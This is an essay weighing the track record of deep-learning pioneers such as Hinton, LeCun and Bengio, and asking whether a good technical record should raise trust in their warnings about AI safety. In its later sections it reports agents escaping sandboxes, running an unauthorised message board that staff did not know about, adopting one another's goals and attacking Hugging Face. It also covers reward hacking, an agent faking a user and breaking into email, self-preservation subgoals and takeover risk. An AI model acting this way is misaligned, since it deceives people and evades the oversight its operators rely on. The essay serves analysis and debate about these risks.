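AlexNet's 2012 breakthrough depended on several developments that had looked unlikely. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told Fei-Fei Li, who built ImageNet, that she had taken the idea "way too far". Support vector machines won the first two ImageNet contests. AlexNet also relied on Nvidia's software that let graphics chips do other kinds of work, and downloads of that software fell for three years after 2009. Hinton's faith in neural networks could have been just as strong and just as reasonable even if the data and chips had come too late for him.

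Leaving out the six scaling claims, the bet that made the founders famous, gives a fairer test of judgment. Of the other 49 settled bets, 38 (78 per cent) held at least in part, so the central bet alone does not account for the record. But the founders did not do better than their colleagues. Across all 55 settled bets, ten of the 38 involving at least one of the four founders failed, compared with one of the 17 from the wider circle. More than half of those 17 were cautious answers to RE•WORK, while the founders' list includes tweets, slogans and offhand remarks, so the choice of quotations may count against the founders.

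Muehlhauser found the same effect in early AI. In the famous quotations from 1957 to 1970, researchers promise thinking machines within a few decades. But in a 1972 survey of computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42 per cent expected it to take more than 50, that is, until after 2022. Herbert Simon famously predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40, and the program won by brute search, although early researchers had hoped that chess would reveal how people think. Simon was right about the direction and wrong about the timing, as Hinton was about YouTube videos.

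Studies of larger collections of predictions have had sampling problems. Muehlhauser looked at 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He warned that the collection might be heavily biased because its compilers knew many of the same people.

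Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was that it was 16 to 25 years away, and they concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that this conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. They had apparently mistaken a column recording how people reached their predictions for one recording who was an expert. Several people, including Schmidhuber, appeared in both groups.

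In Armstrong's corrected figures, 54 per cent of predictions by people working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. But neither study could measure accuracy as the table above does, because human-level AI had not arrived. By 2012 only 15 of the 95 predictions had passed their dates, and all 15 had failed.

Optimists are more likely to enter a field, and people are more likely to publish exciting forecasts. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that choosing forecasters from an optimistic group makes the median predicted date for human-level AI about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary statements instead of surveys makes it less than a decade earlier. The founders had staked their careers on the technology and volunteered most of their dated claims, so both biases probably affect their predictions.

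## What did the founders say about AI safety in the 2010s, and how has it fared?

In the 2010s the founders said far less about the dangers of AI than about neural networks, and the fullest record again comes from the ICML panel of July 2015. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had recently warned that AI might threaten humanity. Kevin Murphy said this fear was a huge distraction from problems such as climate change and inequality, and that the speculation was oversold and needed to stop. According to the *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015*, Bengio and LeCun agreed. Lawrence was more worried about a "digital oligarchy", in which a few organisations would control most of the data.

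Hassabis, who had introduced Musk to AI, said that he had since convinced Musk and that Hawking was less worried after the two of them had talked for three hours. He thought people should be ready for the future but not afraid of it. Musk did not stay convinced, and five months later he helped to found OpenAI, partly because he distrusted DeepMind.

Most of these remarks can't be proved wrong, because Murphy was ranking problems and Hassabis was giving advice. LeCun, however, argued that most of the bad behaviour people fear in human-like AI comes from human traits, not from intelligence, and that an intelligent machine need not inherit those traits. A machine that did inherit them would not refute this claim. But he meant it as a reason for calm, and the machines that were later built began their training by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, from which they could have picked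 up those traits.

Cho ended the session by asking what a company would do if it built a truly working AI agent, perhaps by accident. LeCun, Hassabis and Murphy all replied that it would not happen that way. LeCun expected gradual progress by many scientists working together in companies and universities, and Hassabis thought that nobody could keep such a discovery secret. They were right that no single company would get there in one leap, since several companies built capable agents at about the same time, after years of visible steps. Universities contributed much less than LeCun expected.

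In his email to Cho, Schmidhuber expected that companies would soon have strong business reasons to make "very friendly, not so smart AIs" that pleased their users. He was right about the friendliness, but chatbots are much smarter than he expected. Their friendliness has also become a safety problem. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that developers train chatbots on human approval, and that flattering answers often score better than true ones.

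In January 2015 Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Hassabis signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which called for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". Sutskever went further that December, when he and Greg Brockman wrote in their announcement of OpenAI's founding that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and hard to predict when it might come within reach. In interviews filmed over the next few years, he compared future AI's attitude to people with people's attitude to animals, saying that we do not hate animals but do not ask their permission before we build a highway.

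### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, told an Nvidia conference that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a real problem in the far future, but he saw no way to work on it productively yet.

Within about two years, researchers had found a way to start work on AI safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, who had worked in Ng's group at Baidu, and several colleagues described practical problems that anyone could study on existing systems. One was reward hacking, in which a program earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking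 a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. Researchers later used this method, reinforcement learning from human preferences, to turn GPT-3 into an assistant. Ng may still be right that evil machines are a long way off, but he was wrong that nobody could do useful work on safety yet.

### Hinton in *The New Yorker*

Hinton was gloomier than any of the panellists. In November 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian published *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had prompted much of the alarm about AI. Khatchadourian attended a conference where Hinton and Bostrom met. Hinton said that he did not expect human-level AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use the technology to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton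 answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

His remark about political systems soon came true. In April 2019 *The New York Times* reported that police in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used face recognition about 500,000 times in one month to check whether residents were Uyghurs, a Muslim minority that the state was then detaining in huge numbers.

Khatchadourian also asked whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Hinton replied that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. He used almost the same words in Toronto eleven years later, saying that there are "not many examples in nature" of this (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). His argument about control has hardly changed since 2015, but his predicted date for superintelligence has moved a long way.

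### When would machines match people?

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2015 | No sooner than 2070 |
| 18 researchers and entrepreneurs, in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* | 2018 | 2099 on average |
| Hinton, recalling his earlier view | 2023 | 30 to 50 years, or even longer |
| Hinton | May 2023 | 5 to 20 years |
| Bengio, recalling his earlier view | July 2023 | Decades or even centuries |
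| Bengio | July 2023 | A few years or decades |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years |

These estimates do not all refer to the same thing. Hinton's 2015 answer was about human-level AI, while his 2023 answers were about machines smarter than people. Ford interviewed 23 people, including Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis and Ng, but nearly all of those who gave a year did so anonymously, so nobody can match a date to any of the founders. LeCun preferred making comparisons to giving dates. In 2017 he told *The Verge* that in general intelligence machines were "not even close to a rat".

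### The changes of mind in 2023

On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google so he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the paper he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. His earlier estimate is consistent with the 2070 he had given Bostrom. Two days later he wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence."

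According to a reader's comment under *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, Geoffrey Hinton became worried about superintelligence when his Forward-Forward experiments convinced him that backpropagation was the better method.

In interviews and lectures that spring, Hinton gave another reason, the way digital networks share knowledge. Through data parallelism, ten thousand copies of a network can read different documents and each end up with what all of them have learned. People have to pass on what they know in sentences, because no two brains have the same connections. He has estimated that a sentence carries around 100 bits of information, while copies of a network with a trillion connections can exchange about a trillion numbers at a time.

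Bengio's views changed in the same months. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and he wrote in April that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier. In his May essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, he argued that human-level machine intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines. He reasoned that a computer that could learn as well as a person would outperform people, because digital hardware also gives it advantages such as fast communication and a larger memory. Such a machine could do catastrophic harm, he wrote, if someone gave it goals of its own or goals that did not quite match what people want. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had led him and other leading researchers to revise their estimates of when AI might reach human-level intelligence.

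Three years later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) gave a more personal explanation. He writes that for a long time he played down his colleagues' arguments because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning. He had told himself that if the risks were real they were remote, and that others would find a fix in time. He is describing his own motives from memory, but the account fits Cho's notes, in which Bengio agrees with Murphy that the fear was oversold.

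In 2023 both men changed their estimate of how soon a superhuman machine would exist. Neither said he had discovered new evidence that such a machine would turn against people. Bostrom had argued at length in 2014 that it would, and Hinton already half accepted the argument. LeCun saw the same systems but kept both his estimate and his opinion of the danger, because he did not think language models were on the way to human-level intelligence.

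### Where the four stand in late 2026

Hinton spent the autumn warning politicians. On 16 September he joined the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra in speaking at a private briefing that Bernie Sanders had convened for senators of both parties, as announced in Stan (2026), *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Afterwards he told journalists that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures, according to Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

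In an interview the following week, he described an AI given the task of reducing atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that it should get rid of people, he said, but a really smart one would realise that people had wanted a better world to live in. He therefore worries less about an AI misunderstanding its task than about the subgoals he expects it to work out for itself, such as staying in operation and taking control, because they help with almost any task.

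He wants independent evaluators to test models, as the US Food and Drug Administration has drugs tested, and he told the same interviewer that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. By November he sounded more willing to slow development. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, places him among those who want to do so, and when she asked whether AI might exterminate mankind, he answered, "I think there is a significant chance of that."

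That month he also hosted the second annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where Christiano was the speaker. Hinton told the audience that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

Bengio has gone furthest in telling others what to do. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that the AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October he asked safety-minded employees of the leading AI companies to resign. He does not expect governments to regulate in time, and he rejects the companies' argument that each must win the race because it is the only one that would behave well. As an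 alternative, he founded LawZero in 2025, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

Sutskever has said less. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement in which 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The statement warns of a real risk that AI will improve too quickly for people to understand or control it.

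LeCun disagrees with all three. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *Fortune* in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with rogue agents. The headline combines these two answers. He also called it "incredibly destructive" for the heads of AI companies to say that AI could kill everyone.

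Yann LeCun considers large language models "intrinsically unsafe", and explains why in a segment of Unsupervised Learning's May podcast, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). He thinks they are unreliable but will never be capable enough to threaten humanity.

### Were leaky sandboxes to blame?

The incident that divided them most took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents broke out of their sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. LeCun told *Fortune* that such incidents are "totally preventable". He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

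His explanation has considerable support. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, and they did. Warning signs had appeared in May, when agents that were supposed to be isolated began leaving one another messages on an improvised board. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* that OpenAI's staff, unaware of the board, wiped it in early July while dealing with a security problem. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep blamed the people who designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes the immediate consequences as limited, although observers called the incident the first real case of AI escaping human control.

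OpenAI accepts part of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers gaps in its safeguards as well as faults in the models' training. But the company traced the incident to four kinds of misbehaviour:

1. Reward hacking, the problem that Amodei and his colleagues had described ten years earlier.
2. Persistence on tasks that seemed impossible.
3. Unauthorised communication between agents.
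4. Agents adopting goals from one another.

Nobody had asked for the last two. METR investigated independently and counted 1,206 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and more than 700 that took part in the attack. After the staff wiped the message board, the agents built another within days.

Bengio makes the best case against LeCun in his September post. He argues that training by trial and error produces systems that behave as if they were pursuing whatever earned them rewards, and that larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to get it. If he is right, flaws in the sandbox explain how the agents got out but not why they tried, and each new generation will find flaws that the previous one missed. Two other facts support him. OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had carried out more hacks after it added safeguards, and another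 company's model behaved similarly. Christiano told the Toronto audience about a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public site. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a fake user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email.

LeCun could fairly answer that one company failing twice to secure its computers does not show that securing them is impossible. Bengio writes that his account of the causes should not relieve the companies of responsibility. So both blame the developers, but they disagree about whether better containment would be enough or whether developers also have to change how they train models.

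The dispute returns to LeCun's 2015 remark. Bengio thinks human traits enter the models because the people who wrote their training text were pursuing goals. LeCun could reasonably reply that the systems he wants to build would not learn mainly from text. But Bengio also sees trouble arising from the search for whatever achieves a goal, which needs no human traits. LeCun's proposed systems would choose their actions by searching for the plan that best meets an objective. He believes engineers can write fixed safety rules into that objective. Hinton and Bengio doubt that anyone knows how to write them well enough.

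### Which safety claims can anyone check?

Events have already settled some of the claims, and others can be checked on a specific date. The most important ones may stay unsettled until the harm happens, if it ever does.

In July 2023, Sutskever and Leike announced that OpenAI would try to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years, using a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team. The deadline is July 2027. In November 2025, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies would become much more paranoid about safety once AI began to feel powerful. Less than a year later, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, were calling for a slowdown. Bengio complains that they have kept racing, so Sutskever's forecast has been only partly right.

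Christiano also seems to give a date for his claim. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening sentence in Toronto, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and are in control, and anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, that alone will not prove him wrong, because he claimed a high risk and not a certainty.

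A few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against the founders' warnings. In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years was 10 to 20 per cent. If it is 20 per cent, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through three years safely is 97.8 per cent. If the 30-year risk is only 1 per cent, that chance is 99.9 per cent, so three safe years would favour the lower estimate by a factor of just 1.02. Christiano's claim is easier to test. If "high" means 30 per cent within three years, three years without a takeover would favour an estimate of 1 per cent by a factor of 1.4. That is still weak evidence, and a takeover would settle the question too late for the answer to be useful.

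| Claim | Can anyone check it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It is too early to work on stopping AI from turning evil (Ng, 2015) | Resolved | Failed |
| Political systems will use AI to terrorise people (Hinton, 2015) | Resolved | Held |
| No company will suddenly produce a thinking machine by itself (LeCun, Hassabis and Murphy, 2015) | Resolved so far | Held in part |
| Companies will make friendly, not very smart AIs (Schmidhuber, 2015) | Resolved | Held in part |
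| AI companies will become much more paranoid about safety (Sutskever, 2025) | Resolved | Held in part |
| The industry will recognise that language models are the wrong approach (LeCun, 2026) | Early 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI aims to solve the core problems of controlling superintelligence (Sutskever and Leike, 2023) | July 2027 | Open |
| Machines will be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years (Hinton, 2023) | 2028 to 2043 | Open |
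| There will be no human-level AI before 2070 (Hinton, 2015) | 2070 | Open, but he withdrew it in 2023 |
| An intelligent machine need not inherit human traits (LeCun, 2015) | No, the wording is too loose | Cannot be scored |
| Congress may have one year left to regulate AI (Hinton, 2026) | Not before the harm | Cannot be scored |
| There is a significant chance that AI will exterminate mankind (Hinton, 2026) | Not before the harm | Cannot be scored |
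| There is no reason to worry about extinction (LeCun, 2026) | Not before the harm | Cannot be scored |

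## Should a good technical record raise trust in claims about safety?

Most of the founders' claims about catastrophe will stay untested unless the harm happens, so many people judge the speaker instead of the claim. The argument for deferring to the founders has four steps:

1. From the late 1990s to 2012 most AI researchers dismissed neural networks, while Hinton, LeCun and Bengio kept working on them.
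2. The majority was wrong, which suggests that these three have unusually good judgement about AI.
3. Whether AI is dangerous is a question about AI.
4. So when Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe, their opinions deserve more weight than other people's.

Critics can argue for ignoring the founders' claims about safety with a single example, Hinton's confident and mistaken advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. They say someone who was so sure and so wrong deserves no special trust on superintelligence.

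### What both arguments assume

Both arguments treat success or failure on one question as evidence of a general ability. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) takes this idea to an extreme. Most archaeologists once thought, mistakenly, that the Clovis people were the first settlers of the Americas, about 13,000 years ago. The post suggests, "sort of joking, but also sort of serious", that investors find the economists who rejected this theory early and follow their advice. Few investors would try this, because good judgement about ancient migration may not help them choose shares. Building neural networks and predicting their dangers are much more closely related, but neither argument shows how much skill carries over from one to the other.

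The case for deference also depends on the founders' success having come more from judgement than luck, but people call them founders only because their bet paid off. The case against assumes that Hinton's radiologist forecast resembles the warnings. That forecast was a flat assertion about jobs and a date, whereas he has put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. He also erred in the opposite direction on human-level AI, which in 2015 he did not expect before 2070.

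Critics who discount Hinton's claims about safety because of his mistaken prediction would, to be consistent, also have to discount LeCun's. LeCun said in 2022 that no language model would learn that an object on a table moves when the table does. His mistake is more relevant to safety than Hinton's, because his lack of concern about today's systems rests partly on his low opinion of what language models can learn.

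### How strong is the case for deference?

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 forum essay, describes a friend of the writer who doubted the danger of AI until Hinton spoke out that May. It considers whether the friend was right to change his mind so sharply because of one expert.

The essay credits Hinton, Bengio and LeCun with 30 to 40 years of experience and with being among the few AI researchers of their generation whose approach worked. It gives them less credit because they chose neural networks for their resemblance to the brain, which the author considers the wrong reason, and because they did not foresee how fast AI would progress in the years before 2023. The author concludes that the three deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any single expert deserves less weight on this subject than on most others. Physicists could predict what an atomic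 bomb would do, and climatologists can forecast how fast the Earth will warm, but nobody has comparable expertise about superintelligence.

That comparison is the strongest part of the essay. Physicists and climatologists could calculate an answer from tested theories, but no theory lets anyone calculate what a superintelligent system would do.

The complaint about wrong reasons is weaker. One reader replied that the pioneers imitated the brain because of its abilities, and that the networks they found turned out to be very capable too. The brain did prove that a network could be intelligent, and researchers could use that fact without knowing why it was true. The founders' record partly supports this reply, since their arguments from biology usually got the general direction right but the specific designs wrong.

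The essay also undercounts their recent work. It names SimCLR, a 2020 paper on learning from unlabelled images, as the only big paper by any of the three in five years, but LeCun co-wrote Barlow Twins, an influential 2021 paper on the same problem. A footnote advises discounting Judea Pearl, who worries about AI, and Melanie Mitchell, who does not, on the grounds that their approaches to AI never matched deep learning. This again assumes that skill at building AI carries over to judging its dangers.

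The largest problem is that the essay's rule gives extra weight to Hinton and Bengio, and also to LeCun, who disagrees with them. A reader who followed the rule would still need some way to choose between the two sides.

### When does expertise deserve trust?

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and third-party assessments, signs of interest or bias, and past record.

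Credentials do not help a reader choose between Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, who shared the same Turing Award. Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best of the five kinds of evidence, but he saw that a layperson cannot tell whether answers are right in a subject they do not understand. His solution was that some answers become obvious with time. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. Laypeople can now check the founders' bets on neural networks in the same way, but not their claims about catastrophe.

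Goldman added that a correct answer is most impressive when many answers were possible, because luck can easily explain success on a yes-or-no question. Whether neural networks would work was close to a yes-or-no question. Predicting which method would work was much harder, and only seven of the 25 settled bets that named a method were fully right.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when people should trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied the skill of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that trust requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues and an expert who has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection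 before the blood tests did. People who pick shares do not, because any useful public information is already in the price.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how each would do, even after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein also found that a professional can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a related one. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail.

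Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected experts' forecasts for years and published the results in 2005. His highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task itself was impossible. Tetlock later wrote that his experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

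By contrast, keeping score can identify people who are much better than the baseline at short-range forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites evidence from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock called the best forecasters superforecasters.

### Network design, timelines and catastrophe

The two conditions give different answers for different kinds of claim.

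| Kind of claim | Is the environment regular? | How soon does feedback come? |
|---|---|---|
| Which network designs work | Yes, other laboratories can usually repeat a result | Days to months |
| When AI will reach some level | Partly, since many trends are smooth but new ideas arrive irregularly | Months for a benchmark, decades for human-level AI |
| Whether AI will cause a catastrophe | Nobody knows, because no superhuman system has existed | Not until it is too late |

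Only claims about design meet both conditions, and even there experience did not save Hinton from capsules.

Claims about timelines can improve when the people making them get feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters again underestimated AI most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

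That is a reason to give extra weight to what people in the field predict about AI over the next year or two. It does not extend to their predictions about human-level AI, because nobody has ever received feedback on those. Muehlhauser quotes a 1967 prediction by Marvin Minsky, who was as eminent in his day as Hinton is now, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

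The founders can learn almost nothing about catastrophe directly from experience. But the two conditions apply to intuition, and people can also reason correctly about things they have never seen. A founder's argument could therefore be good even though their gut feeling is worth little, so the listener has to examine the argument.

### The tournament on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, tested whether accuracy on near-term questions correlates with any particular view of long-term risk. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

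In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results, including four on AI. The percentages are the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

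| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25 | 7.2 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

The specialists did better on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, probably in part because the specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists seem to expect fast progress in their own technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Four results are too few to show how much of their advantage on AI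 came from knowledge and how much from optimism.

Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and another that continued the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is a reason to prefer the combined forecast of many people to that of one famous person.

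The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. But the test could have missed a modest link, because the participants were similar in skill and 38 questions measure skill only roughly. Optimists and pessimists had also agreed on many of the short-term questions, so those questions could not distinguish the two groups.

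The next batch of questions will be settled in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and specialists gave it 9 per cent.

### Is it a matter of knowledge?

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI researchers to find out why they disagree. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, two-thirds from academics. The respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other expected advanced AI to be more like an agent and develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent also thought that people generally overstate them.

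Many respondents did not know the main arguments. One is instrumental convergence, Hinton's point that the same subgoals, such as staying in operation, help with almost any task. Only 21 per cent knew it at least fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The evidence is thin, because the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Participants' opinions hardly changed after Field gave them a short passage to read. Ignorance also can't explain LeCun's scepticism, since he argued about instrumental convergence in public with the computer scientist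 Stuart Russell in 2019.

Still, the survey counts against treating skill at building networks as expertise in safety. Respondents who worked on safety knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others but much more about safety.

### How much is a correct prediction worth?

Suppose an expert either has real insight into AI or is merely lucky. Someone with insight gets a claim of direction right 80 per cent of the time, and a lucky one 50 per cent, like a coin. Bayes' rule then gives

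new odds of insight = old odds × P(result | insight) / P(result | luck)

A hit multiplies the odds of insight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a miss multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the odds start even, one hit raises the probability of insight from 50 to 62 per cent. Ten independent hits multiply the odds by about 110 and raise the probability to 99 per cent.

Correct predictions that follow from one idea are much weaker evidence of insight than independent ones. Suppose that after an expert has bet correctly on larger networks, nine more bets follow almost automatically, each coming true 95 per cent of the time for an insightful expert and 94 per cent for a lucky one. Each of the nine multiplies the odds that the expert is insightful by only 1.01, so all ten correct bets together multiply them by 1.76, compared with about 1.6 for the first alone.

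Comparing the founders and their colleagues with a coin is also too generous to them. Of their claims about direction that proved clearly right or wrong, 31 were right and nine were wrong. If the claims were independent and someone without insight would have done no better than a coin, that record would multiply the odds that they had insight by about 560. But many of the claims were safe, so an ordinary researcher would have got more than half of them right. If an ordinary researcher would have been right 75 per cent of the time, each correct claim multiplies the odds by only 1.07 and each wrong one by 0.8. The whole record then multiplies them by 0.99, so it is no evidence of insight.

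Even if someone is 99 per cent sure that a founder has insight into networks, that insight still has to carry over to safety. If it does so for one such person in five, and the rest do no better than chance, the founder will be right about a yes-or-no safety question 56 per cent of the time. The one in five is a guess, and nobody has the data for a better estimate.

### The same record and opposite conclusions

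Hinton and LeCun have similar technical records but disagree about safety, so a good record doesn't show that someone's view of safety is right. Of Hinton's 11 settled bets, eight held at least in part and three failed. Of LeCun's ten, seven held at least in part and three failed. They signed two of these bets together, with Bengio. LeCun has "zero concerns" about AI incidents that alarm Hinton and Bengio.

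Counting opinions does not help much either. If each opinion is right 56 per cent of the time and all three are independent, LeCun's disagreement cancels out one of the other two opinions, leaving a 56 per cent probability that the warnings are correct. If Bengio were only repeating Hinton, the probability would be 50 per cent.

Goldman used the case of a guru and his followers to show that a second believer adds evidence only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Someone who hears another person's reasons, looks for objections and then agrees does add evidence. Bengio seems to have done this, because he has his own argument about how training by trial and error produces goals. But he and Hinton have worked together for decades, and they changed their minds within months of each other after seeing the same chatbots.

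### Who gains from which answer?

Goldman thought that an expert's interests were often among the easier things for a layperson to discover. He cited a 1999 comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

Nearly everyone in the argument about AI has something to gain. LeCun's start-up depends on the premise that language models are a dead end, and he previously worked for Meta, which builds them. Governments are funding Bengio's laboratory to develop a safer kind of AI, and that funding would be hard to justify if the ordinary kind were safe. Sutskever's company is called Safe Superintelligence. Hinton gave up his job at Google and has no comparable business, but he is now famous for his warnings as well as his work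 on neural networks, and retracting the warnings would embarrass him.

Company heads have mixed motives when they estimate AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of disaster with an expert panel's estimate of a 2 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Amodei runs Anthropic, and a frightening estimate could advertise the power of its products or encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. It could also lead to restrictions on Anthropic itself.

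Whole fields can be biased too. Goldman warned that researchers may exaggerate their evidence to attract funding, a temptation both for people who study AI's dangers and for people who promote its benefits.

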